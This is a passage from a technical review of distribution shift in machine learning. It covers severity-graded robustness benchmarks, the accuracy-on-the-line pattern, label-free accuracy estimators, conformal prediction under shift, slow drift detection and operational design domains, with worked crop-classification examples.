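The difference probably depends on whether the same features work at every severity. A shape that remains visible through heavy noise is also visible through light noise. But the strokes of a digit turned by 80° are in different places from those of a digit turned by 20°, so learning to recognise one may not help with the other. Developers should therefore include intermediate severities in the training data unless tests show they are unnecessary.

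### Pretrained features and unfamiliar noise

Li and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model pretrained on a very large set of captioned images. They left its network unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its features (linear probing). On clean digits, this did as well as a network trained from scratch. But at the first noise level, the CLIP version of ResNet-50 dropped over 40 points more than the network trained from scratch, and the gap kept widening until the noise reached a moderate level.

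Such noise was probably rare in CLIP's training images. The results for rotation, a more familiar change, support this explanation. Pretrained models were only slightly worse than networks trained from scratch at mild and moderate angles, and much better at large ones. Including slightly noisy digits in the linear classifier's training data also made some pretrained models considerably more robust, so their features still contained useful information. The experiment shows the danger of adapting a pretrained model on clean data alone, but it does not show that pretraining itself makes models fragile.

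### Accuracy on the line

These results seem to conflict with a pattern reported in *Accuracy on the Line*. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and tested each on its training distribution and on shifted data. Accuracy was usually lower on the shifted data, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. More training data, longer training or different settings moved a model along a common line relating the two accuracies.

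The points fall closest to a straight line after a probit transform, which converts an accuracy into a position on a normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. R² is the share of the variation that the line explains.

| Training data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | New photographs collected in a similar way | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The test photographs with added fog | 0.990 |
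| Satellite images from before 2013 | Later images, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | New cameras | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The test photographs with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. The inputs of two classes are normally distributed around μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in each of d directions. A linear classifier with coefficients θ then has a probit accuracy of θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖). The shift multiplies μ by α, moves it a distance β in a random direction and multiplies σ by γ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

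|new probit accuracy − (α/γ) × old probit accuracy| ≤ (β/(γσ))√(2 log(2/δ)/d).

When d is large, a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed θ, so the right-hand side is small. If α/γ = 0.5, a model with 97.7% accuracy drops to 84.1%, and one with 84.1% drops to 69.1%. A stronger shift lowers α/γ equally for every model, so severity curves in this setting can cross only within the small deviations the bound allows.

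Two models' accuracy curves can cross when the shift affects some features more than others. Suppose one classifier uses a feature with class means of ±0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and another uses a feature with class means of ±2 and a standard deviation of 1. Their accuracies are 99.9% and 97.7%. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 to both features reduces these to 76.7% and 96.8%, and the curves cross when the noise reaches about 0.11. Doubling both original standard deviations instead would give 93.3% and 84.1%, so the first classifier would remain more accurate.

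Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise with the same covariance as the photographs, so that it was strongest where the images already varied most. R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. The noisy digits that Li and colleagues used are therefore close to the case where the line is known to fail.

The line can also fail without artificial noise. Among models that detected tumours with 95% accuracy in tissue from the hospitals used in training, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue. The line therefore seems most dependable for new collections of similar data, and it seems to break down most when a shift damages some features and leaves others intact. Even where the line holds, a developer needs labelled data from the shifted conditions to find its slope.

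The best method can also change with the kind of shift. Wiles and colleagues found that CycleGAN helped most with correlated attributes, while pretraining on ImageNet helped most when some groups were rare in the training data. Unlike Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, they found large gains over an ordinary baseline in many cases.

### Realistic images at several severities

Noise and rotation are easy to grade, whereas snow or an artistic style is not. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used an image generator to grade them. For each class and shift they trained a LoRA update and added it to the generator's parameters with a weight s:

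θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA.

For example, raising s gradually adds snow while keeping the object's shape roughly the same. The benchmark has 14 weather and style shifts at five severities, with 192,168 images from 100 ImageNet classes. An automatic filter removes images that no longer show the right object, and a user study found that about 1% of the remaining images still had this fault.

For a single image, the failure point is the smallest shift strength s at which a classifier gets it wrong. In tests of more than 40 classifiers, failures accumulated gradually as snow increased but clustered around s = 1.5 for the cartoon style. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that some classifiers began to label the cartoons as comic books, which is an ImageNet class. If so, some of the failures near s = 1.5 reflect an ambiguous label rather than an inability to recognise the object.

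The models ranked in the same order at every severity for cartoons, but their order changed with severity for paintings. A standard vision transformer (ViT) lost less accuracy than the other architectures at low severities and more at high ones. Averaged over all shifts and severities, it lost 93% as much accuracy as AlexNet, an early neural network. DeiT-3, a transformer of the same size with a more modern training procedure, lost 61% as much. Changing the training procedure thus made almost as much difference as changing the architecture, which varied the loss from 57% to 93% of AlexNet's.

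### When mild changes do more harm

The accuracy of models that answer questions about images does not always fall steadily as image damage becomes more severe. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 such models with 42 kinds of image damage at three severities each, plus seven simple changes such as turning the image upside down. On MMBench, a set of questions that depend strongly on the image, the nine main models scored between 85.3% and 90.7% with undamaged images.

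| Change to the image | Average loss on MMBench |
|---|---|
| Strong reduction in brightness | 1.6 points |
| Mild glass blur | 8.1 points |
| Reversed colours | 10.1 points |
| Upside-down image | 10.3 points |

Glass blur, which displaces small groups of pixels, harmed performance more in its mild version than in its strong one, so testing only the strong version would have underestimated the risk. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the models are sensitive to such changes because they process images in small patches, and displaced pixels disrupt the patterns within a patch, while darkening an image does not.

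Averages obscure how much the damage varies from one change to another. Depending on the model, between 64% and 91% of the mild changes lowered accuracy by at most one point, yet each model lost between 26 and 34 points under its worst change. Larger models did not reliably withstand the changes better. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL was more accurate than the 4-billion-parameter version on undamaged images, but its worst loss was 30.2 points, compared with 26.3. All the models had open weights and at most 30 billion parameters, so stronger current models may have different weaknesses.

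These results also show that severity needs a definition, because a scale based on how bad an image looks to people may not match how difficult the image is for a model. Developers can still use such a scale if it describes the conditions they expect, but they should measure performance at several points on it and not assume that the model does worst at the strongest shift.

### Accurate and stable predictions of traffic

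Outside image recognition, developers can often create a controlled shift by dividing existing data differently. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) did this in *ControlledShifts* for models that predict where vehicles and pedestrians will move. They held out three groups in turn from about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes, namely the 15% with the most irrelevant road users, the 15% with the highest safety-relevance scores, and scenes with unusual road layouts. In the first test they also removed the irrelevant road users from the held-out scenes, which should not change what a good model predicts.

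The table gives the error in the final position, in metres, for the best of six predicted paths. Each arrow goes from the error on familiar scenes to the error on held-out ones. The simple baseline uses only a vehicle's own past movement.

| Model | Irrelevant road users | Safety-relevant scenes | Unusual roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 11.4 → 12.8 | 11.0 → 11.3 | 8.0 → 7.7 |
| AutoBot | 2.6 → 3.3 | 2.8 → 3.3 | 2.5 → 3.5 |
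| SceneTransformer | 4.4 → 5.5 | 3.8 → 4.1 | 3.9 → 4.6 |
| Wayformer | 2.4 → 2.9 | 2.1 → 2.4 | 2.7 → 2.9 |
| MTR | 3.2 → 3.9 | 3.2 → 3.5 | 3.2 → 3.5 |

When Navarro and colleagues instead divided the scenes at random, errors on held-out scenes rose by less than 1% on average. AutoBot was more accurate than Wayformer on familiar roads but less accurate on unusual ones.

Each model is scored on quality, which compares its errors with the baseline's, and on stability, which compares its errors with those it makes when the data are divided at random. The two rankings are almost opposite. Wayformer has the highest quality, while the baseline is the most stable because it predicts badly everywhere. A small drop in accuracy alone is therefore not a good reason to choose a model.

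The stability score also mixes robustness with difficulty. On the test with unusual roads, the baseline scores 1.19 (1 means no change) because both parts of that data split are easier for it than a random sample. The choice of error measure matters too. On the safety-relevant scenes, Wayformer had the smallest position errors, but 6.6% of its predictions came too close to another road user, compared with 3.2% for AutoBot.

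Each of these tests measures performance at only two levels of shift. Safety scores and counts of road users are continuous, so dividing the held-out scenes into several levels would show whether errors rise gradually or jump.

### Robots under single and combined shifts

In robotics, models with nearly perfect scores on standard tests can perform very differently from one another once conditions change. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 robot-control models on simulated household tasks, applying 22 changes before a task began and 20 while the robot was working. The table gives success rates for five of them.

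| Model | Standard conditions | Changes before the task | Changes during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |

FastWAM did better than π0.5 under standard conditions and worse under both kinds of change. Across all 17 models, changes during the task lowered the success rate by an average of 26.5 percentage points, but this average hides complete failures. OpenVLA-OFT never succeeded when the test altered the timing of its control signals, whereas LingBot-VA still succeeded 86.7% of the time. The benchmark sets the size of each change separately for each task rather than in graded levels, so its results do not show how much change a model tolerates before it fails.

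Performance under single shifts can also be a poor guide to performance under combined ones. Five models succeeded 70% to 88% of the time when the fit between an object and its container changed, and 87% to 99% of the time when the object's colour changed. If the two changes caused failures independently, success under both would be between 63% and 87%, but the actual rates were 9% to 13%. The test had eight tasks, and these rates are all close to one in eight, so each model may have succeeded at only one task. The combination may have made some tasks extremely hard or impossible, in which case the low rates would be weak evidence about the models. Other combinations were much less harmful. When the object's size and the table's texture both changed, success was still 74% to 83%.

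As with the noisy digits, training on shifted data helped with some changes far more than others. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* fine-tuned π0.5 on ten demonstrations for each of eight tasks, then tested it on different tasks with five types of change. Average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. With obstacles in the robot's path, success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%, but with a displaced camera it rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%.

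## Judging whether a model can be trusted under new conditions

Developers often have to decide whether to use a model before they have labelled data from the new conditions to test it on. Suppose a classifier identifies crops in satellite images. Its seven training regions have annual rainfall from 400 to 1,000 mm, in steps of 100 mm. A ministry wants to use it in a region with 1,200 mm, provided that it misclassifies at most 15% of the fields. The developer knows the new region's descriptor, its rainfall, but has no labels from it.

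### How far away the new conditions are

The new region has 200 mm more rain than the nearest training region. With several descriptors, the answer depends on how the developer measures distance. The Mahalanobis distance takes account of correlations between descriptors:

d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

where μ is the mean of the training descriptors and Σ is their covariance matrix. Suppose wetter training regions are usually warmer too, with a correlation of 0.9. A region one standard deviation above average in both rainfall and temperature has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.0. A region one standard deviation above average in rainfall and one below in temperature has a distance of 4.5, although both are equally far from the average in ordinary distance.

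The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a combination of conditions is, which may not match how much that combination increases the model's error. If temperature does not affect how crops look, a cool, wet region is no harder for the model than a warm, wet one, even if it is more unusual. The most useful distance is whichever best predicts errors in held-out regions, but seven regions are too few to compare many candidates. No distance between descriptors can reveal a factor that the descriptors leave out, such as irrigation.

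### What held-out regions predict

The developer can imitate the new situation with the labelled regions:

1. Choose a test region and remove it from the training data, along with every region closer to it than the distance of interest.
2. Train the model again on the remaining regions, including the choice of settings.
3. Measure the error in the test region.
4. Repeat this for other distances and test regions, fit a line or curve to the errors, and read off the value for the target.

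Removing only one region at a time would test a distance of just 100 mm. To test 200 mm at the wet end, the developer removes the regions with 900 and 1,000 mm and tests on the wetter one. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Distance from the nearest training region | Error at the wet end | Error at the dry end |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mm | 11% | 9% |
| 200 mm | 10% | 14% |
| 300 mm | 17% | 11% |

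A straight line fitted to the six results predicts an error of 12% at 200 mm, which would be acceptable. But the 95% prediction range for a single new region runs from 4% to 20%, so the developer cannot rule out an error above the limit. The true uncertainty is larger still, because the six results come from only two test regions. A line fitted to moderate distances would also miss a sudden loss of accuracy at larger ones.

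Holding out random fields would give a much more precise estimate, but only of performance in familiar regions, because the training data would contain other fields from the same regions. With 1,400 held-out fields and an error of 8%, the standard error is only 0.7 percentage points. In the driving tests of Navarro and colleagues, accuracy barely fell on random splits, but the average error in final position rose by 21% in the test with irrelevant road users.

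### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled images

Images of a new region are usually available before labels. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses such unlabelled images to estimate a model's accuracy. The developer uses labelled validation data from the training regions to find the threshold at which the share of fields with higher confidence equals the share the model classifies correctly. For example, if the model is right on 92% of these fields and its confidence exceeds 0.6 on 92% of them, the threshold is 0.6. If its confidence exceeds 0.6 on only 85% of the new region's fields, the estimated accuracy there is 85%. In their experiments, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

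*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) instead compares the predictions of several networks. Miller and colleagues found a linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data, but fitting that line requires labels. The rate at which pairs of networks agree often follows nearly the same line, and measuring it requires no labels. A developer can therefore fit the line to agreement rates and use it to estimate a network's accuracy in the new region from its known accuracy on familiar data. If the agreement rates do not lie on a line, that is a sign that the method is unsuitable.

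All such estimates depend on assumptions about the shift. Garg and colleagues prove that, for an arbitrary classifier, the data determine accuracy on the target only if they also determine P(Y|X) there. For example, suppose a model labels green fields as wheat and brown fields as maize. In the training regions, the two crops are equally common, and 90% of wheat fields and 30% of maize fields are green. The model therefore misclassifies 20% of the fields, and 60% of all fields are green.

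In a new region, 78% of the fields are green. If a green field is as likely to be wheat as before (covariate shift), the model's error is 22%. If wheat has instead become more common and each crop looks the same as before (label shift), the error is 14%. The unlabelled images are the same in both cases, but the model meets the ministry's limit only under label shift.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten estimators on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. It scored each estimator on how well it ranked the models by their true accuracy, from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one. The last column counts the estimators that scored above 0.7.

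| Shifted data | ATC | Agreement | Estimators above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificially damaged photographs (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 of 10 |
| Satellite images from other times and regions | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 of 10 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 of 10 |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 of 10 |
| Faces of blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 of 10 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 of 10 |

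The satellite result is encouraging for the crop model, but an estimator can rank models correctly and still be wrong about how accurate each one is. Confidence is misleading on the face images because most blond people in the training data are women. Models therefore confidently classify blond men as not blond, and estimators that rely on confidence count these mistakes as correct predictions.

Networks can also agree because they make the same mistake. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested detectors for such agreement between probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to a network's internal signals. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For one type of probe, a detector trained with labels from the target data scored 0.82, while one trained on other datasets scored 0.64. A probe's own confidence margin, which needs no labels, scored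 0.71. For the other type of probe, the margin did better than both trained detectors.

Labels from the target conditions are therefore worth some effort to collect. If the error is near 12%, a random sample of 100 labelled fields gives an estimate accurate to within about 6 percentage points, whatever the type of shift.

### Prediction sets

If the error rate remains uncertain, the developer can have the model output a set of possible crops for each field. Conformal prediction makes these sets large enough to contain the right label with a chosen probability 1 − α, known as the coverage. It uses a score that measures how badly a label fits an input, such as one minus the model's probability for that label. The developer computes this score for the true label of each of n calibration examples held out from training. The threshold q is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of these scores, and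 the prediction set for a new field contains every label with a score of at most q.

Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee holds for any model, however poor, if the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Fields from a new region are not exchangeable with fields from the old ones. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that even for familiar regions, calibrating on pooled data guarantees coverage only for the mixture of regions, not for each one. For example, overall coverage can be 90% when it is 95% in six regions and 60% in a seventh.

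Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for a change in the inputs by weighting the calibration scores. The weight of an input is the ratio of its density in the target to its density in the training data:

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_training(x).

For a new input x, calibration example i counts for a share

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)),

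and q is the smallest score at which the shares of all examples with scores up to q add up to at least 1 − α. The share left over for x itself counts as an infinite score, so if the calibration shares never reach 1 − α, the set contains every label.

Weighting by the ratio of target to training input densities restores the coverage guarantee if the ratio is correct, P(Y|X) is unchanged, and every input in the target can also occur in the training data. To estimate the ratio, the developer can train a classifier to distinguish unlabelled target inputs from training inputs. In an experiment on aerofoil noise with five input variables and an intended coverage of 90%, actual coverage was 82.2% without weights, 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated weights.

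The ratio is much harder to estimate for images. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest that if a low-dimensional variable z affects the label only through the inputs, the ratio of the densities of z can be used instead of the ratio of the input densities. This would work for a new mixture of familiar regions, but not for the region with 1,200 mm of rain, where the ratio is undefined because no calibration field has that rainfall.

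### Weighting by descriptor

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, instead let the developer fix weights wᵢ between 0 and 1 in advance, for example according to time or location. This requires no density ratio, and P(Y|X) may change. If the examples are independent,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 Σ w̃ᵢ TV(Pᵢ, P*), with w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ),

where Pᵢ is the distribution of calibration example i, P* is that of the new example, and TV is the total variation distance. Under the earlier smoothness condition, it follows that

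coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2L Σ w̃ᵢ‖zᵢ − z*‖.

Suppose the developer has nine calibration fields, wants 80% coverage, and weights each field by 200 mm divided by the difference between its rainfall and the new region's.

| Region | Difference in rainfall | Scores of its three fields | Weight wᵢ | Share w̃ᵢ of each field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mm | 200 mm | 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 800 mm | 400 mm | 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
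| 400 mm | 800 mm | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

Without weights, the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.60. With weights, the shares of all scores up to 0.60 add up to only 0.68, so the threshold rises to 0.80, where the total is 0.84. If the model gives a new field probabilities of 55% for wheat, 30% for barley and 15% for maize, the unweighted set contains only wheat, while the weighted set contains wheat and barley. The weighted set is larger because the model's scores were higher in the most similar region.

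If L is 0.025 per 100 mm, the bound guarantees coverage of 66% with these weights and 59% with equal ones. Both are well below 80%, although actual coverage may be much higher. More extreme weights would bring the bound closer to 80%, but they would leave fewer effective examples and widen the sets. Even with the weights in the table, a target of 90% would make every set contain all the crops, because the nine shares add up to only 0.84.

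Barber and colleagues tested descriptor-like weights on the 2020 US presidential election. They used counties in the Eastern time zone to predict changes in the Democratic vote elsewhere, and gave more weight to counties with similar populations in 2016. The weights raised coverage from 74.3% to 82.0%, against a target of 90%, and to 84.0% when the model was also fitted with weighted data. On Australian electricity data, weights that favoured recent observations raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%. In the election data, where the change of place was large, the weights closed only about half of the gap to the target.

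*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) notes that giving recent data more weight fails when a heatwave resembles an event from two years ago more than one from two days ago, and describes networks that learn which past examples are similar. *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2026) derives a bound with a term like the one above, L times a weighted average distance, but notes that L is unknown and that the bound can be far from the actual coverage. *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026) shows that weights that decrease with distance never give a larger average distance than equal weights. Weighting by descriptor is therefore a sensible default, but nobody can verify its guarantee from the calibration data alone.

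*Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) extends the bound to models that keep learning as data arrive, but the guarantee starts from 1 − 2α, which is 80% when the nominal coverage is 90%. The methods in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) handle both sudden changes and smooth drift, but they need the true label after each prediction, which may not be available for a crop model until after the harvest.

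A different approach treats whole regions as the calibration examples. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) develops conformal methods for data grouped in this way. In a simple version, the developer finds the threshold that each held-out region would have needed and uses the largest. If the new region is exchangeable with the m old ones, this threshold is high enough with probability at least m/(m + 1), which is 87.5% for seven regions and 95% for nineteen. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) similarly keeps a label if it passes the threshold of any training domain. But a region that the ministry chose because it is wetter than all the others is not exchangeable with them.

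### Drift that escapes notice

Conditions can also change once the model is in use. A common check compares the latest window of data with the one before. This detects a sudden change, such as a new camera, but it can miss a slow one, because the difference between consecutive windows is too small to stand out from the noise.

Suppose the average brightness of the images rises by 0.02 standard deviations a week, and each weekly window contains 1,000 images. The difference between two weekly averages has a standard error of 0.045. An alarm set at three standard errors would go off in only 0.6% of comparisons between adjacent weeks, barely more than the 0.3% expected without drift. After half a year the average has moved by 0.52 standard deviations, more than eleven standard errors. Comparing each week with a fixed reference window from the start of use would probably have set off the alarm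 after about seven weeks.

The same arithmetic applies to the coverage bound. If the distribution moves by at most ε in total variation per step, it can move by up to kε over k steps, so the earliest calibration data become steadily less reliable even though each step is small.

Comparing with a fixed reference also raises alarms for harmless changes such as the seasons. The developer can reduce these alarms by comparing each window with reference data from similar conditions, for example this January with the first January. It is sensible to compare adjacent windows as well, since this shows sudden changes more quickly. Neither check detects a change in P(Y|X) if the images stay the same.

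### Unknown classes in changing data

A crop model may also be applied to a crop that was absent from its training data. *T-QPM* (Naiknaware and Sekeh, 2026) addresses this problem for vision-language models, which process images and text together. Its method has to reject images of unknown classes but still accept those of known classes whose appearance changes over time. It leaves the pretrained model CLIP unchanged and combines four scores, which compare an image and its caption with text descriptions and typical visual patterns of the known classes.

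T-QPM updates the visual patterns at every time step and retrains the two numbers that set the weights for two of the scores. The threshold for accepting an image stays fixed from the first step, and training penalises step-to-step changes in the share of known images that pass it.

The table gives the percentage of unknown images that each method accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known images. The known images are photographs from ten successive periods.

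| Method | Step 2 | Step 8 |
|---|---|---|
| DPM | 41.5% | 46.7% |
| MCM | 31.1% | 39.3% |
| LoCoOp | 24.8% | 30.8% |
| T-QPM | 17.4% | 20.5% |

T-QPM performed best and declined least over time, but the paper elsewhere gives 10.3% for the same test at step 2, so its exact performance is unclear. The measure also sets a new threshold at each step, so it does not show whether the original threshold still accepts 95% of known images. The penalty has the same weakness as comparing adjacent windows, because a loss of one point per step adds up to six points between steps 2 and 8 without a large change at any step. T-QPM also needs labelled images of the known classes at every step, which the developer of the crop model does not have.

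### Specifying the conditions of use

Engineers in some fields already define acceptable conditions by ranges of parameters. In automated driving, SAE International's standard J3016 uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions under which a system is designed to work, which can include the type of road, speed, weather and time of day. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same term in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, and asks developers to define the relevant operating parameters and monitor whether inputs stay within the specified limits. For a system that finds runways in camera images, the parameters might include altitude, distance, visibility and the angle of the sun.

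Many of these parameters are continuous descriptors, so a specification of this type can be used to check whether z lies within the approved range. It doesn't guarantee accuracy by itself, but it limits the conditions for which the developer has to provide evidence, and it lets the system hand over control or stop operating when a measured parameter leaves its range. Setting a separate range for each parameter can still allow untested combinations, such as high speed in heavy rain.

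An unrecorded factor can make the evidence misleading even when every recorded parameter is within its range. Suppose a vehicle's detector misses 2% of objects in normal light and 30% when a wet road reflects the sun, but the specification does not mention reflections. If reflections occurred in 5% of the tests, the measured error is 3.4%. On a route where they occur 40% of the time, the error is 13.2%, even though every recorded parameter may be the same as in the tests. Monitoring the images could reveal the reflections because they are visible, but it could not reveal a factor that changes only the correct labels.
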